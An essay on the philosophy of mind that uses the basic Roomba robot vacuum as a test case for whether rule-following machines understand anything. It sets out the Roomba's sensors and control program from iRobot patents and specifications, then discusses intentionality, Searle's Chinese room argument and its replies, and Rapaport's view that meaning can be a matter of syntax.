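# Can a Roomba understand anything? Rules, sensors, meaning and agency in a simple robot

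## What does the question about the Roomba ask?

The Roomba is a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot began selling in 2002. The idea came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted a household machine whose behaviour would emerge from its contact with the physical world. By the time *Designing a minimalist socially aware robotic agent for the home* appeared in 2014, iRobot had sold more than 10 million of them. The early models, the basic Roombas, had no camera and kept no map. They reacted to bumps, drops, walls and dirt.

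People sometimes talk about such machines as if they had minds. Datteri (2026) gives the example of someone saying that the robot vacuum wants to go to the kitchen. Philosophers of mind ask whether statements like this are ever literally true. The basic Roomba is a convenient machine to ask about because an engineer can describe nearly everything that happens inside it.

A basic Roomba crosses a kitchen floor and hits a chair leg. Its bumper moves inward, a signal changes, and the program turns the wheels to send the robot in another direction. Does the robot understand that something is in its way?

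When a Roomba bumps into something and turns, one person can say it understood because turning was the right thing to do, while another can say it didn't because its sensor would have sent the same signal for a wall or a foot. They may agree about every physical detail of the collision but disagree about what it takes to sort the world into kinds of thing, and about what understanding requires.

### Three ways of sorting

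A syntactic category is a class of internal states that a program treats alike because of their form, regardless of what they stand for. Suppose the Roomba's program stores the state of the bumper as a bit, 1 for pressed and 0 for released, and has a rule that turns the robot when the bit is 1. If an engineer rewired the circuit so that a doorbell set the bit to 1, the robot would turn whenever a visitor rang, and the program would run exactly as before.

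The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad built this idea into his definition of a symbol system, whose eight criteria jackmastermind, in *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem*, sets out. The rules of such a system work "purely on the shape of the symbol tokens". Harnad also requires that an interpreter be able to assign the symbols a meaning systematically, so a syntactic category may well line up with something in the world. The program simply makes no use of the fact. (He further requires that the symbols combine into longer strings, which a lone bumper bit hardly does. Only the point about form matters for the Roomba.)

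A feature-based category is a class of things in the outside world that a system treats alike because they set off the same sensor reading. Chair legs, walls, sleeping dogs and human feet all press the bumper, so the basic Roomba treats them the same way. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ compares the robot with a sea urchin, which cannot tell a boat's shadow from a predator overhead. Sensors and programming, rather than needs like the urchin's, shape the Roomba's sensory world.

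A system uses a semantic category when it represents a thing as being of some kind and can be right or wrong about it. Suppose the basic Roomba had the category *obstacle* in this sense, and grit jammed its bumper in the middle of an open floor. The robot would be making a mistake, because it would represent an obstacle where there was none. A purely syntactic description of the same event contains no mistake, because it says only that the bit reads 1 and the wheels turn. A description in terms of features contains no mistake either, because the grit is just another thing that presses the bumper. The dispute is about whether the robot really has a category like *obstacle*.

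Roboticists use the word "semantic" differently. In *Semantics for Robotic Mapping, Perception and Interaction* (2021), a survey of the field, semantic information includes class labels of increasing specificity, such as "object", "indoor object", "furniture" and "chair". A robot that attaches "chair" to a spot on its map has semantic information in this sense. But the label may not mean anything to the robot, because a program can handle the word "chair" by its form alone, just as it handles the bumper bit.

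### Content, aboutness and agency

Philosophers use the word "content" for how a state represents the world to be. Content determines when the state is correct. For example, the belief that the chair is by the table is true if the chair is there, and becomes false when someone moves it away. A state with content also has intentionality, which means that it is about something. Allen (2001) explains in *Intentionality* that "intentional" ordinarily means "on purpose", while the philosophical term covers beliefs, desires and representations generally. Such states can be about things that do not exist, as when a person wants to ride a unicorn. The jammed bumper would be another simple example, because its state would be about an obstacle that is not there.

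The content of a nonhuman state can be hard to put into words. Allen discusses an observer who says that a dog, Fido, believes a squirrel ran up the tree. Several philosophers distrust such reports because "squirrel" has associations for people, such as a kinship with rats, that a dog may be insensitive to. Allen thinks that an observer could spell out the dog's belief at greater length by carefully comparing what dogs and humans can tell apart. Describing the Roomba's state at the chair leg requires similar care. "Something is in my way" refers to a self, an object and a route, but a defender of the robot might claim only a much simpler content, such as "blocked here".

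Intentionality can also be borrowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) describes a driver who looks at a fuel gauge and comes to believe that the tank is half empty. The belief is about the fuel, and the gauge only represents the fuel to the driver. The gauge has derived intentionality, which is aboutness that designers or users give it. An engineer who reads a Roomba's bumper signal and concludes that the robot has hit something uses the signal as the driver uses the gauge. Original intentionality is aboutness that a system has by itself.

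Allen reports that the philosopher John Searle credits human minds with original intentionality and computers, at best, with derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett once agreed about computers, but he later argued that human intentionality is also derived, from the body's role as a survival machine for its genes. If Dennett's later view is right, the Roomba's intentionality can't be dismissed for being derived, because human intentionality is derived too.

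An intentional agent acts because of its own beliefs, desires or intentions. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. Long, Sebo, Butlin and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, add that these states must work together in the right way to turn perception into behaviour. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a similar view as common in philosophy, that agency is the capacity for action caused by mental states. By these standards, the basic Roomba is an intentional agent only if it turns because, roughly, it believes the way is blocked and wants to keep cleaning.

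Some notions of agency are weaker than intentional agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* mentions a use of "agent" broad enough to include anything that senses its surroundings and responds, even a thermostat. Minimal agency is somewhat stronger because it requires goal-directed activity, though not beliefs or concepts. A robot could have minimal agency without being an intentional agent.

### Four senses of "understand"

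The first sense of "understand" is practical competence. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) develops a view he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that to say someone has understood is to say they can do something in the right way. The ability need not involve language. It can be sorting objects correctly by some feature, which the Roomba seems to do with its bumper.

Stokhof himself requires much more for understanding. His watch reminds him to stand up every hour, even when he is ill and should be left alone. He concludes that the watch does not understand, because its response lacks autonomy, and he connects understanding with other abilities, including deliberating, deciding and caring. He also says that understanding comes in degrees and can be judged relative to a group, as when a child understands something well for a four-year-old. On this view, a fair verdict on the chair leg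 case might be that the robot understands very little, though perhaps quite a lot by the standards of vacuum cleaners.

Understanding can also mean grasping a meaning, as when someone understands a sentence or a warning light. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes an influential school in the philosophy of language that treats questions about meaning as fundamentally questions about understanding. For the Roomba, the question is whether the bumper signal means anything to the robot or only to the people who built it. Searle was using this sense in the 1980 paper that introduced his Chinese room thought experiment, where he wrote that programs of the kind he was criticising have "only a syntax but no semantics" (quoted in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*).

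A third meaning of "understand" is to grasp why something happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with plain knowledge. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain, but understanding why a coffee cup spilled requires connecting the spill to something else, such as a knee that jostled the table. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and held that to understand a thing is to place it in a network of possibilities. For the Roomba, this would mean grasping that the chair leg stopped it and that it would have rolled on if someone had pushed the chair in. The basic Roomba cannot compare what happened with what might have happened, so it does not understand in this sense. It also lacks what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole subject such as politics.

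The last sense is conscious comprehension, which is understanding that the subject feels. *Doing and Feeling*, a blog exchange with a chatbot, defines a conscious state as one that it feels like something to be in, and gives a burglar alarm as an example of a system that inspects its own states without feeling anything. Nothing about a bumper switch suggests that the Roomba differs from the alarm in this respect. Brooks leaves open whether people will ever build robots with mental states. It is less clear that feeling matters to understanding in the other senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Believers in conspiracy theories, for example, often have a strong feeling of understanding without actually understanding.

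So for the chair leg, the answer may be a qualified yes for competence, no for the grasp of why, very probably no for conscious comprehension, and undecided for the grasp of meaning. People can argue for a long time if they don't say which sense they mean. InPitzotl and Daemon, two members of an online philosophy forum, argued this way about an imaginary robot that goes to a shop and buys bananas. Daemon held that a robot cannot understand language because understanding requires experience. InPitzotl agreed that the robot has no experiences, but compared it with Joe, a man who speaks English but no Dutch. Both Joe and the robot come back with bananas when asked in English, and neither does when asked in Dutch. InPitzotl asked what experience adds to that account. They agreed about what the robot could do, but Daemon was talking about conscious comprehension and InPitzotl largely about competence.

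In *An Essay Concerning Robotic Understanding*, Feldman (1990) added suffixes to verbs, as in "understand/h" and "find/r", apparently to distinguish their human sense from their robotic one.

### The argument in steps

The case against the Roomba can now take a definite form:

1. The robot acts only on syntactic and feature-based categories.
2. Neither kind of category, nor both together, makes a semantic category.
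3. Understanding requires semantic categories.
4. So the robot understands nothing.
5. Intentional agency requires understanding.
6. So the robot is no intentional agent.

This is a reconstruction. It joins together claims that are familiar from debates about minds and machines, and it belongs to no particular author.

The logic is sound provided that two words are read in the right sense. One is "only" in (1), which has to exclude anything beyond sorting by form and by sensor reading. Otherwise, a philosopher might agree that such sorting is never enough for meaning, but say that the robot's states also have something else, such as a function that its designers gave them.

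The argument also needs "understanding" to keep the same sense from (3) to (5). If it means competence, (3) needs a defence, because a system may be able to deal with things well without representing them as being of some kind. If it means a grasp of why something is so, (5) looks too strong, because a creature could presumably act on a belief without being able to explain anything. If it means conscious comprehension, (5) depends on whether beliefs and desires have to be felt, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* reports that philosophers hold both views. The argument is strongest if "understanding" means a grasp of meaning, since (3) is then close to true by definition and (5) is plausible because beliefs and desires have content. The argument then depends mainly on (2).

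Each premise has opponents. A person can reject (1), the claim about how the robot works, and still accept the engineers' account of it. List holds that a correct description of a machine's algorithm does not rule out a higher-level description in terms of beliefs and goals. Anyone who applies this view to the Roomba will object to the word "only" in (1).

People reject (2), the claim that these two ways of sorting never add up to meaning, for quite different reasons. The title of Rapaport's *Semantics as Syntax* (2017) expresses the view that meaning is a matter of syntax. The online essay *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* ties meaning to how well a system's internal variables correlate with the world. It finds the thermostat's correlation with temperature poor, so rejecting (2) does not commit one to finding meaning in simple machines. Allen describes another position, that of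 the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who bases intentionality on biological function.

Those who equate understanding with ability reject (3). Stokhof, for example, sees little sense in identifying understanding with any structural condition, such as having a particular type of representation. Daemon can accept (3) and add that understanding also requires experience.

Opponents of (5) think a system can be an agent without first passing a test of understanding. For some, the right sort of goal-directed behaviour is enough. InPitzotl counts both a cat and the banana-buying robot as agents but not a heat-seeking missile, so it is unclear whether a Roomba would qualify. Others consider how well a system's behaviour can be predicted. Dennett calls something an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by treating it as a rational agent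 with beliefs and desires. List takes this kind of predictive success as evidence of agency but does not define agency by it.

Someone could also accept (6) without caring about the steps that lead to it. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) describes sceptics who doubt that a mere artifact, however complicated, could ever act of its own accord. They would deny that the Roomba is an agent even if it understood chair legs perfectly.

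## How does a robot vacuum tell one thing from another?

Premise (1), that the robot acts only on syntactic and feature-based categories, is a claim about engineering, and the people who built the Roomba have published enough for outsiders to check most of it. *Method and system for multi-mode coverage for an autonomous robot* (Jones and Mass, 2004), a patent that iRobot owns, describes the sensors and control program of an early design. *Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020) explains to general readers how the Roomba works. The Open Interface specification (iRobot, 2015) lists the values that the sensors produce and explains how to drive the wheels from a computer.

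Patents describe designs and their possible variants, so the Roombas sold in shops may have used different timings and distances. The specification covers the later 600 series, which still relied on bumps and infrared light rather than a camera.

### What sets off each sensor

In *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, Brooks borrows the word *Merkwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll for the part of the world that a creature can sense. Biologists have to work out an animal's Merkwelt by experiment, but an engineer can work out a robot's by measuring what makes each sensor change and tracing the value through the wiring and code.

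The bumper is a piece of plastic across the front of the Roomba, with a sensor near each end. In the patent's design, pressing the bumper interrupts a beam of infrared light, while Jones's later account mentions ordinary switches. Either way, each sensor is on or off. Because the bumper gives a little, a knock on the right sets off the right sensor slightly before the left one. The program uses this delay to assign the contact to one of six regions along the bumper. The two sensors therefore give the robot a rough direction, but no information about what it hit.

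Four cliff sensors each shine infrared light at the floor and measure how much comes back, which is very little at the top of a staircase. iRobot's specification gives the strength of this signal as a number from 0 to 4095, and also as a single bit that is 1 for a cliff. The program detects a cliff only as a weak reflection, so a floor that absorbed infrared light would presumably count as one too.

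The wall sensor works in a similar way but points out from the robot's right side and has a range of about two centimetres. A reflection here means that something is close. Jones and Mass state that the robot cannot tell a wall from another solid obstacle.

A spring pushes each wheel down when the floor no longer holds it up, and this triggers the wheel-drop switch. *Designing a minimalist socially aware robotic agent for the home* recommends the switch as a reliable way to detect that someone has lifted the robot. But Jones and Mass point out that driving onto a lamp base or a pile of cords can also trigger it.

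According to iRobot's patent, *Debris sensor for cleaning apparatus* (Landry, Cohen and Ozick, 2005), the dirt sensor is piezoelectric and produces a small electrical pulse when a bit of debris strikes it. The program can respond by cleaning the same spot more thoroughly, and if there are separate sensors on the left and right, the robot can also steer towards the debris. Other accounts conflict with the patent. Some owners on online forums think that the sensor measures how dirty the carpet under the robot is. RTÉ describes models that detect particles on the floor using high-frequency sound waves, and *Designing a minimalist socially aware robotic agent for the home* attributes to Brooks a vacuum that judged dirtiness by the amount of light.

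RTÉ is therefore right to compare the sensor to an ear, but it responds to impacts and doesn't need to send out sound waves. Some newer robot vacuums do use ultrasound, which The Robot Report describes as a way to measure distances and identify floor types. Explain that Stuff's *Roomba* reports that the designers considered an optical dirt sensor but rejected it because it would clog.

Based on the patent, dirt to a Roomba is whatever strikes its sensor enough to trigger the rule. As RTÉ points out, it has nothing to do with the colour of old food or the smell of dust. A dried coffee stain doesn't count because it never strikes the sensor, while spilled glass beads would count even though their owner might not call them dirt.

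### How the program picks an action

Jones recalls people advising him to program the robot to remember which parts of a room it had vacuumed, as a person does. But a robot can't remember where it has been unless it can find out where it is, and around 2000 the sensors for that would have added more than $1,000 to the Roomba's cost. Counting wheel turns is cheap, but wheels slip and the errors add up. So Jones and his colleagues had to make the robot clean without knowing its position.

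They relied largely on random movement, which is slow. Jones and Mass estimate that a randomly moving robot needs about five times as long as one following a perfect path to reliably clean 98% of an empty room. Furniture makes this worse because it divides the room into something like separate chambers, and a randomly moving robot is slow to get from one to another. iRobot nevertheless defended random movement for years. The company argued that passing over the same place several times cleans it better, according to IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CTO Paolo Pirjanian Talks Present and Future of Robotics*.

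Jones and Mass mixed random movement with other patterns so that the robot would reach more of the floor. They built the program from behaviours, which are small rules that send commands to the motors, usually in response to sensor readings. All the behaviours run at the same time. If two send conflicting commands, a piece of code called an arbiter passes on the one from the higher-priority behaviour and ignores the other.

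The robot drives straight ahead, at about 0.3 metres per second, when no other behaviour is active. Several behaviours for covering the floor have higher priority and can override this one. One is a spiral, in which the robot's turns gradually widen by the formula *r* = *aθ*, where *r* is the turning radius, *θ* is the total angle turned since the spiral began, and *a* is a constant that sets the gap between the loops. The spiral ends when the robot bumps into something or has travelled a set distance.

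The robot follows a wall by responding to changes in its wall sensor. When the sensor stops detecting a reflection, the robot veers right, towards the wall, and turns more and more sharply until the reflection returns. Then it veers left until the reflection disappears again. The robot moves along the wall in a shallow zigzag, without the program ever needing to measure how far away the wall is.

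After a collision, the bounce behaviour turns the robot away in a random direction within a permitted range, such as 90 to 270 degrees from the obstacle. The program gets its random numbers from the last few bits of a timer. In the patent's preferred design, the robot starts by moving in a spiral and switches to wall following at the first bump. It then alternates between bouncing, usually for 6 to 13 collisions, and following walls for a few metres.

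The escape behaviours override all of these when the readings suggest that the robot is stuck, for example because a motor keeps stalling. They typically make it turn on the spot by a large random angle. When a cliff sensor first goes off, turning away from the cliff overrides everything else.

### The chair leg, from switch to wheels

When a robot driving straight ahead hits a chair leg with the right side of its bumper, the bumper moves in and the right-hand sensor changes state. According to iRobot's specification, the robot updates its stored sensor values every 15 milliseconds, and at 0.3 metres per second it travels less than half a centimetre in that time. In the specification, the bumper and wheel-drop readings share one byte. The last bit stands for the right side of the bumper and the one before it for the left, so the collision changes the byte from 00000000 to 00000001.

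The numbering is arbitrary. In iRobot's specification, 1 means a bump on the right and 2 means a bump on the left. *Designing a minimalist socially aware robotic agent for the home*, which describes robots built on an iRobot base, reverses these. The category is syntactic in the sense that either code works as long as the rest of the program follows the same convention.

Jones explains the next step with a simplified program that has only two behaviours, Cruise and Escape. It might look like this:

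```
repeat forever:
    cruise = DRIVE_FORWARD

    if left_bit == 1 and right_bit == 1:
        escape = SPIN_LEFT or SPIN_RIGHT   (arbitrary choice)
    else if right_bit == 1:
        escape = SPIN_LEFT
    else if left_bit == 1:
        escape = SPIN_RIGHT
    else:
        escape = NOTHING

    if escape != NOTHING:
        send escape to the motors
    else:
        send cruise to the motors
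```

When the right bumper's bit is 1, Escape sends a command to spin left. Cruise still sends its command to drive forward, but the arbiter (the last four lines) passes on only Escape's, so the right wheel turns forwards and the left wheel backwards. An outside computer can order the same movement through the Open Interface with the numbers 137, 0, 200, 0, 1. The 137 means "drive", the next two numbers set a speed of 200 millimetres per second, and the last two make the robot turn anticlockwise on the spot. Once the bumper is clear of the chair leg, the bit returns to 0 and the robot drives forward again.

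Jones writes that when the left switch closes, Escape "knows there's been a collision on the left", but the rule only checks whether a particular bit is 1. RTÉ says more cautiously that when a Roomba meets an obstacle, "it just knows it can't move forward". Even this goes beyond what the bit establishes, because an obstacle such as a cat might move out of the way.

In the full program in the patent, the robot's response to bumping a chair leg depends on what it was doing and how long the contact lasts, as well as on the sensor reading at that moment. If the robot is spiralling, the bump ends the spiral. If it is following a wall, the bump can make it turn anticlockwise by 14 to 44 degrees to line up with the new obstacle. If the bumper stays pressed for five seconds, the robot makes a large turn, and after about ten seconds it shuts down.

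### What the robot treats alike

The table shows how the design groups some things that people would keep apart.

| What happens | What the sensors register | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the robot hits a wall, a chair leg, a cat or a hand | Bumper pressed | Turns and drives off in another direction |
| The robot gets wedged under a sofa, or someone keeps a hand against the bumper | Bumper stays pressed | Makes large turns, then shuts down |
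| A wall or the side of a cupboard is close on the right during wall following | Infrared reflection from the side | Steers along it |
| The robot reaches the top of a staircase | Very little infrared light comes back from the floor | Turns away from the drop |
| A wheel goes over an edge, the robot climbs a lamp base, or someone picks it up | Wheel drops | Slows down or turns, and shuts down if the wheel stays down |
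| Grit, sugar or beads hit the dirt sensor | Electrical pulses | Cleans the same area more thoroughly |

Walls and hands each appear in more than one row because the robot's response depends on which sensor they affect and for how long. No row is specifically for walls or for hands.

The robot can sometimes treat a chair leg differently from a wall. The patent describes a version of the program that stops following an obstacle once the robot has turned through 360 degrees, which soon happens when it circles a chair leg but not when it follows a long straight wall. The program still has no category for chair legs, because a bucket would trigger the same rule.

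### Does the robot keep a model of the room?

People sometimes say that the basic Roomba keeps no model of its surroundings and only reacts to what is happening now. It has no map, but it does have a memory. The processor in the patent has 256 bytes of working memory, in which the program stores the running time, the distance travelled, the behaviour in control, the current motor commands and the average distance between bumps. After each bump it updates the average like this:

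new average = ¾ × old average + ¼ × latest distance

If the average distance between bumps is 2 metres and the robot then travels only 0.4 metres before each of the next three bumps, the average falls to 1.6, then 1.3, then about 1.1 metres. When the average is high, the program starts another spiral, which suits an open floor. When it is low, the robot may be trapped between the legs of a chair, so it follows the edges with its bumper to find a way out. When it is very low, the robot makes large turns.

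The average depends on the room but contains little information about it, and the robot can easily be wrong about its situation. Jones and Mass say the robot starts a spiral after about six metres without a bump because it may have plenty of open floor to clean or may be stuck with its wheels spinning. The program counts wheel turns as distance, so it can't distinguish these cases at first, but a spiral is a reasonable response to both. If the robot still hasn't bumped into anything three metres after the spiral ends, the program treats it as stuck and has it make a large turn.

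In the preferred design in Jones and Mass's patent, the owner presses a button for a small, medium or large room, defined as 11.1, 20.8 or 27.9 square metres. Jones and Mass suggest setting a minimum distance and a minimum and maximum running time for each size. The robot stops when it has reached both minimums, or when the maximum time is up. Forum users have claimed that a Roomba estimates the size of a room from its longest run without a bump and uses the estimate to decide when to stop, but the patent does not describe this method.

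The forum claim may still be true of later models without cameras. One user credits it to a 2010 iRobot interview, and other accounts also say that users had to set the room size only on the first models. The program could record the longest distance between bumps and allow more cleaning time when it was larger. This method would be simple but crude. An eight-metre corridor one metre wide could produce the same longest run as a square room with an eight-metre diagonal, which has four times the floor area. Whether the recorded number would represent the room's size is a question for theories of meaning.

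The robot learns nothing about particular places from any of this. In *Roomba and Intelligence*, Kulchenko complains that his robot kept getting stuck in the same five-inch gap between a floor transition and a thick carpet. Brooks is right that the early Roombas did not learn where they got stuck, but he also writes that they did not adapt their behaviour to past experience at all. That is a little too strong if they used the running average, which changes what the robot does after a series of short runs.

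Brooks also remembers early Roombas stopping under beds. Many customers had never cleaned there before, so the dirt bin often filled up there, and the robot then played a little tune and shut down where it was. The program had a rule for a full bin but no category for places that are hard for the owner to reach.

Premise (1) therefore needs a small correction, because the basic Roomba acts on stored numbers as well as current readings. In the patent's design, one of those numbers comes from a person pressing a button. But the program still handles the numbers by their form, and the average groups places together only because they produce similar readings over time. If "sensor reading" can include a pattern of readings, the engineering supports the premise, but it doesn't settle whether the robot's states also have meaning.

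### Maps and cameras in later models

Later robots could detect obstacles before hitting them. *Coverage Robot Mobility* (2008) describes a robot that slows down when a proximity sensor registers an object ahead, then keeps moving until it touches the object.

According to *Roombas* (Azad, 2025), mapping came with the Roomba 980 in 2015. Brooks explains that the mapping models have a camera that points upwards, and the program stores visual features along with a rough estimate of how far the robot has travelled. The estimate quickly becomes inaccurate, since the direction of a carpet's fibres can change it by 10%. But when the camera picks up a stored feature again, the program can use the match to correct its estimate of the robot's position. Engineers call this method simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. It lets the robot keep track of the areas it has covered and drive in straight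 lines, which customers seem to prefer.

The map Brooks describes holds little besides the layout of the space. A Roomba can detect that a rug tassel has tangled its brushes, and reverse them to free itself, without recording where the tassel was. *IRobot Dirt Dog*, an online encyclopedia article, says that from the eighth generation on, Roombas kept their maps between runs, and that owners could divide a map into rooms and name them. An owner can then send the robot to clean only the kitchen.

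Azad dates the ability to avoid things like cords and pet waste to the j7+ model of 2021. Camera systems usually recognise objects with a neural network, a program trained on many labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network until it tends to give new pictures the labels people would give them, usually with a score for how well each label fits. The robot can then follow a rule such as avoiding anything that scores highly as a cord. This lets it treat a cord and a sock differently even if neither would press the bumper.

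Brooks describes an experiment showing how much a network's categories can differ from human ones. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune started with computer-generated images that a network rated as very unlikely to show, say, a guitar. Over many generations, they combined the equations behind the images and kept those whose images scored higher. Eventually the network gave labels with more than 99% certainty to some images that looked like random noise to people.

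An engineer can find out what counts as an obstacle for a basic Roomba by reading a few lines of code and pressing the bumper. Finding out what counts as a cord for a trained network is much harder, because the network's features come from training rather than from rules someone wrote down.

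## Can following rules amount to understanding?

According to premise (2), sorting by form and sorting by sensor reading never amount to a semantic category. The best-known argument for the claim about form is Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to work at Yale by Roger Schank and his colleagues, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people would infer, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it understood the story.

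Searle tested this idea by imagining himself doing the program's job. He knows no Chinese. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, and people outside give him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and passing other symbols back. Unknown to him, the first batch is background information about restaurants, the second is a story, and the third is questions about the story. The symbols he passes back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

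In 1984 Searle turned this into a short formal argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

- Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
- Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
- Therefore, programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

The third line is essentially the syntactic half of (2), and the Chinese room is Searle's evidence for it. The words "by itself" matter because a symbol can mean something even when a machine handles it purely by its shape, as a printer does with the word "dog". The philosopher Georges Rey similarly argues that a computer's symbols can have meanings even if the rules for handling them never mention those meanings. If Searle is right, a rule for the bumper bit is not enough to make the bit mean anything to the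 Roomba, but the bit could still get a meaning from somewhere else.

### A person inside the robot

Schank's computer dealt only with text. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, because its symbols would then be connected to the things they stand for.

Searle points out that people who make the robot reply concede that thinking is more than handling symbols, since the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by shape as before. Searle therefore thinks the camera and limbs add no understanding.

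The basic Roomba's program is short enough for a person to follow by hand. Imagine someone in a booth with a rulebook. Slips of paper reading 00000000 arrive through a slot, until one arrives reading 00000001. According to the rulebook, when the last digit is 1 and the digit before it is 0, the person must write 137, 0, 200, 0, 1 on a card and push it out. A few slips later, the slips read 00000000 again. Occasionally, the person must also add three quarters of a number in a notebook to a quarter of a new number.

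The person in the booth doesn't know that the Roomba outside has hit a chair leg, turned left and driven off. The slips could just as well come from a lift or a parcel-sorting machine. A clever person might notice that the 1 usually disappears after a card goes out, and guess that the cards have some effect. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks Searle would eventually learn what the Chinese symbols meant if he acted among Chinese people. But the Roomba's program contains no instruction to guess, so a person who worked out the meanings would be doing more than the program does.

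A person in the booth can carry out the Roomba's program without any idea of obstacles, rooms or dirt. This is less surprising than Searle's original result, because the Chinese room's answers seem to come from someone who understands Chinese, whereas turning away from a chair leg is much weaker evidence of understanding. The example of the doorbell wired to the bumper bit already showed that the program runs the same way whatever the bit stands for.

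The booth doesn't show that the robot's signals are meaningless. The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but he thought Searle was wrong about the robot reply. In his view, a person sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal connection between the symbols and the world, but another kind might work. A real Roomba has a different kind of connection, with a wire in place of the person reading slips.

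The person would also be much slower than the wire. If the person took ten seconds to handle each slip, a Roomba moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel three metres before it responded to the top of a staircase. Dennett argues that speed is essential to intelligence because a system has to keep up with its surroundings. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. Searle could avoid the problem by imagining a person fast enough to keep up, who would still see only digits.

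### The robot as a whole

Some critics of Searle argue that the person in the Chinese room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the notes and the stored symbols, and that this whole system understands Chinese. This argument is called the systems reply.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A critic might say that he now has two systems inside him, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

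The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed with Searle. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he compares the person who has memorised the program to Mr Hyde, and the process that person carries out to Dr Jekyll. The process might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, if it meets certain other conditions for understanding. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, makes a similar argument. If someone outside the room asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be about Searle. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so Searle's failure to understand them doesn't show that nobody does.

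Searle's answer works less well for the Roomba because the whole system includes the bumper and wheels as well as the processor. A person could memorise the rulebook and keep the running average in their head, but the bumper and wheels would remain outside. The person could also do the work of those parts by crawling across the floor and turning whenever they hit something. They would then understand that they had hit a chair leg, but only because they could feel it with their own body, so this wouldn't show whether the Roomba understands anything.

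The systems reply therefore allows that the robot could understand even if no part of it does, but it gives no reason to think that the robot does. In the Chinese room, the reason for thinking the system understood was its fluent conversation, and a basic Roomba does nothing comparable. Searle also warns against crediting a system with understanding merely because it takes something in, processes it and puts something out. His stomach can be described as doing this too, and he assumes that stomachs understand nothing.

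Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a human, people could not resist crediting it with a mind. He thinks that if they learned that a person inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, they would instead regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Psychologists could test whether people really react this way. Even if they do, their reaction would only show that they no longer needed to mention a mind to explain the behaviour.

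### Could meaning consist of syntax?

William Rapaport rejects the syntactic half of (2). In *Semantics as Syntax*, he defines syntax as the study of relations within one system, and semantics as the study of relations between two, such as a set of words and the things they stand for. Semantics therefore seems to need a second system that syntax lacks. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, argues that a mind can supply this by representing the second system inside itself. People don't have direct access to water, only to its effects on their brains, and their word for water is in their brains as well. The link between the word and its meaning is then a link between two things in the same system, and a computer can handle such links by form alone.

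Rapaport borrows an example from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who suggests that the brain represents numbers as words, as written digits and as positions on a mental number line. The number line can give meaning to the words and digits, even though all three representations consist of neurons firing.

Rapaport's main example is Helen Keller, who grew up deaf and blind. At a well house, she felt water on one hand while her teacher spelled W-A-T-E-R into the other with finger movements. Keller later said that the key to her success was learning that everything has a name. Rapaport takes this to mean that she could sort the contents of her mind into words, things and the naming relations between them. He thinks her earlier situation was much like Searle's in the Chinese room, and that a computer could escape it in the same way. His example is Cassie, a program that stores its beliefs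 as a network. To store the belief that humans are mammals, the network uses one node for humans, another for mammals and a third for the belief that connects them, with further nodes for the English words.

A basic Roomba has hardly anything like this. The closest case may be its cliff sensors, since the robot stores the strength of each reflection as a number as well as a single cliff bit. Someone who shares Rapaport's view could perhaps say that the number gives the bit a meaning, roughly "very little light is coming back". But this is far from the idea of a staircase, and the program has no separate representation of staircases to connect it to. So Rapaport can be right that (2) is false in general while the Roomba still understands almost nothing.

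The philosopher Jason Ford objects that Keller was never in a Chinese room, because she could connect the finger movements with the feeling of water, while Searle had no way to connect the Chinese characters with what they stood for. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, answers that he had assumed the robot reply, so Searle should also get input from cameras and other sensors. Rapaport counts this input as more symbols, because a computer turns it into ones and zeros and a brain turns it into neuron firings. He argues that people also have only symbols to work with, and since people understand, symbols must be enough.

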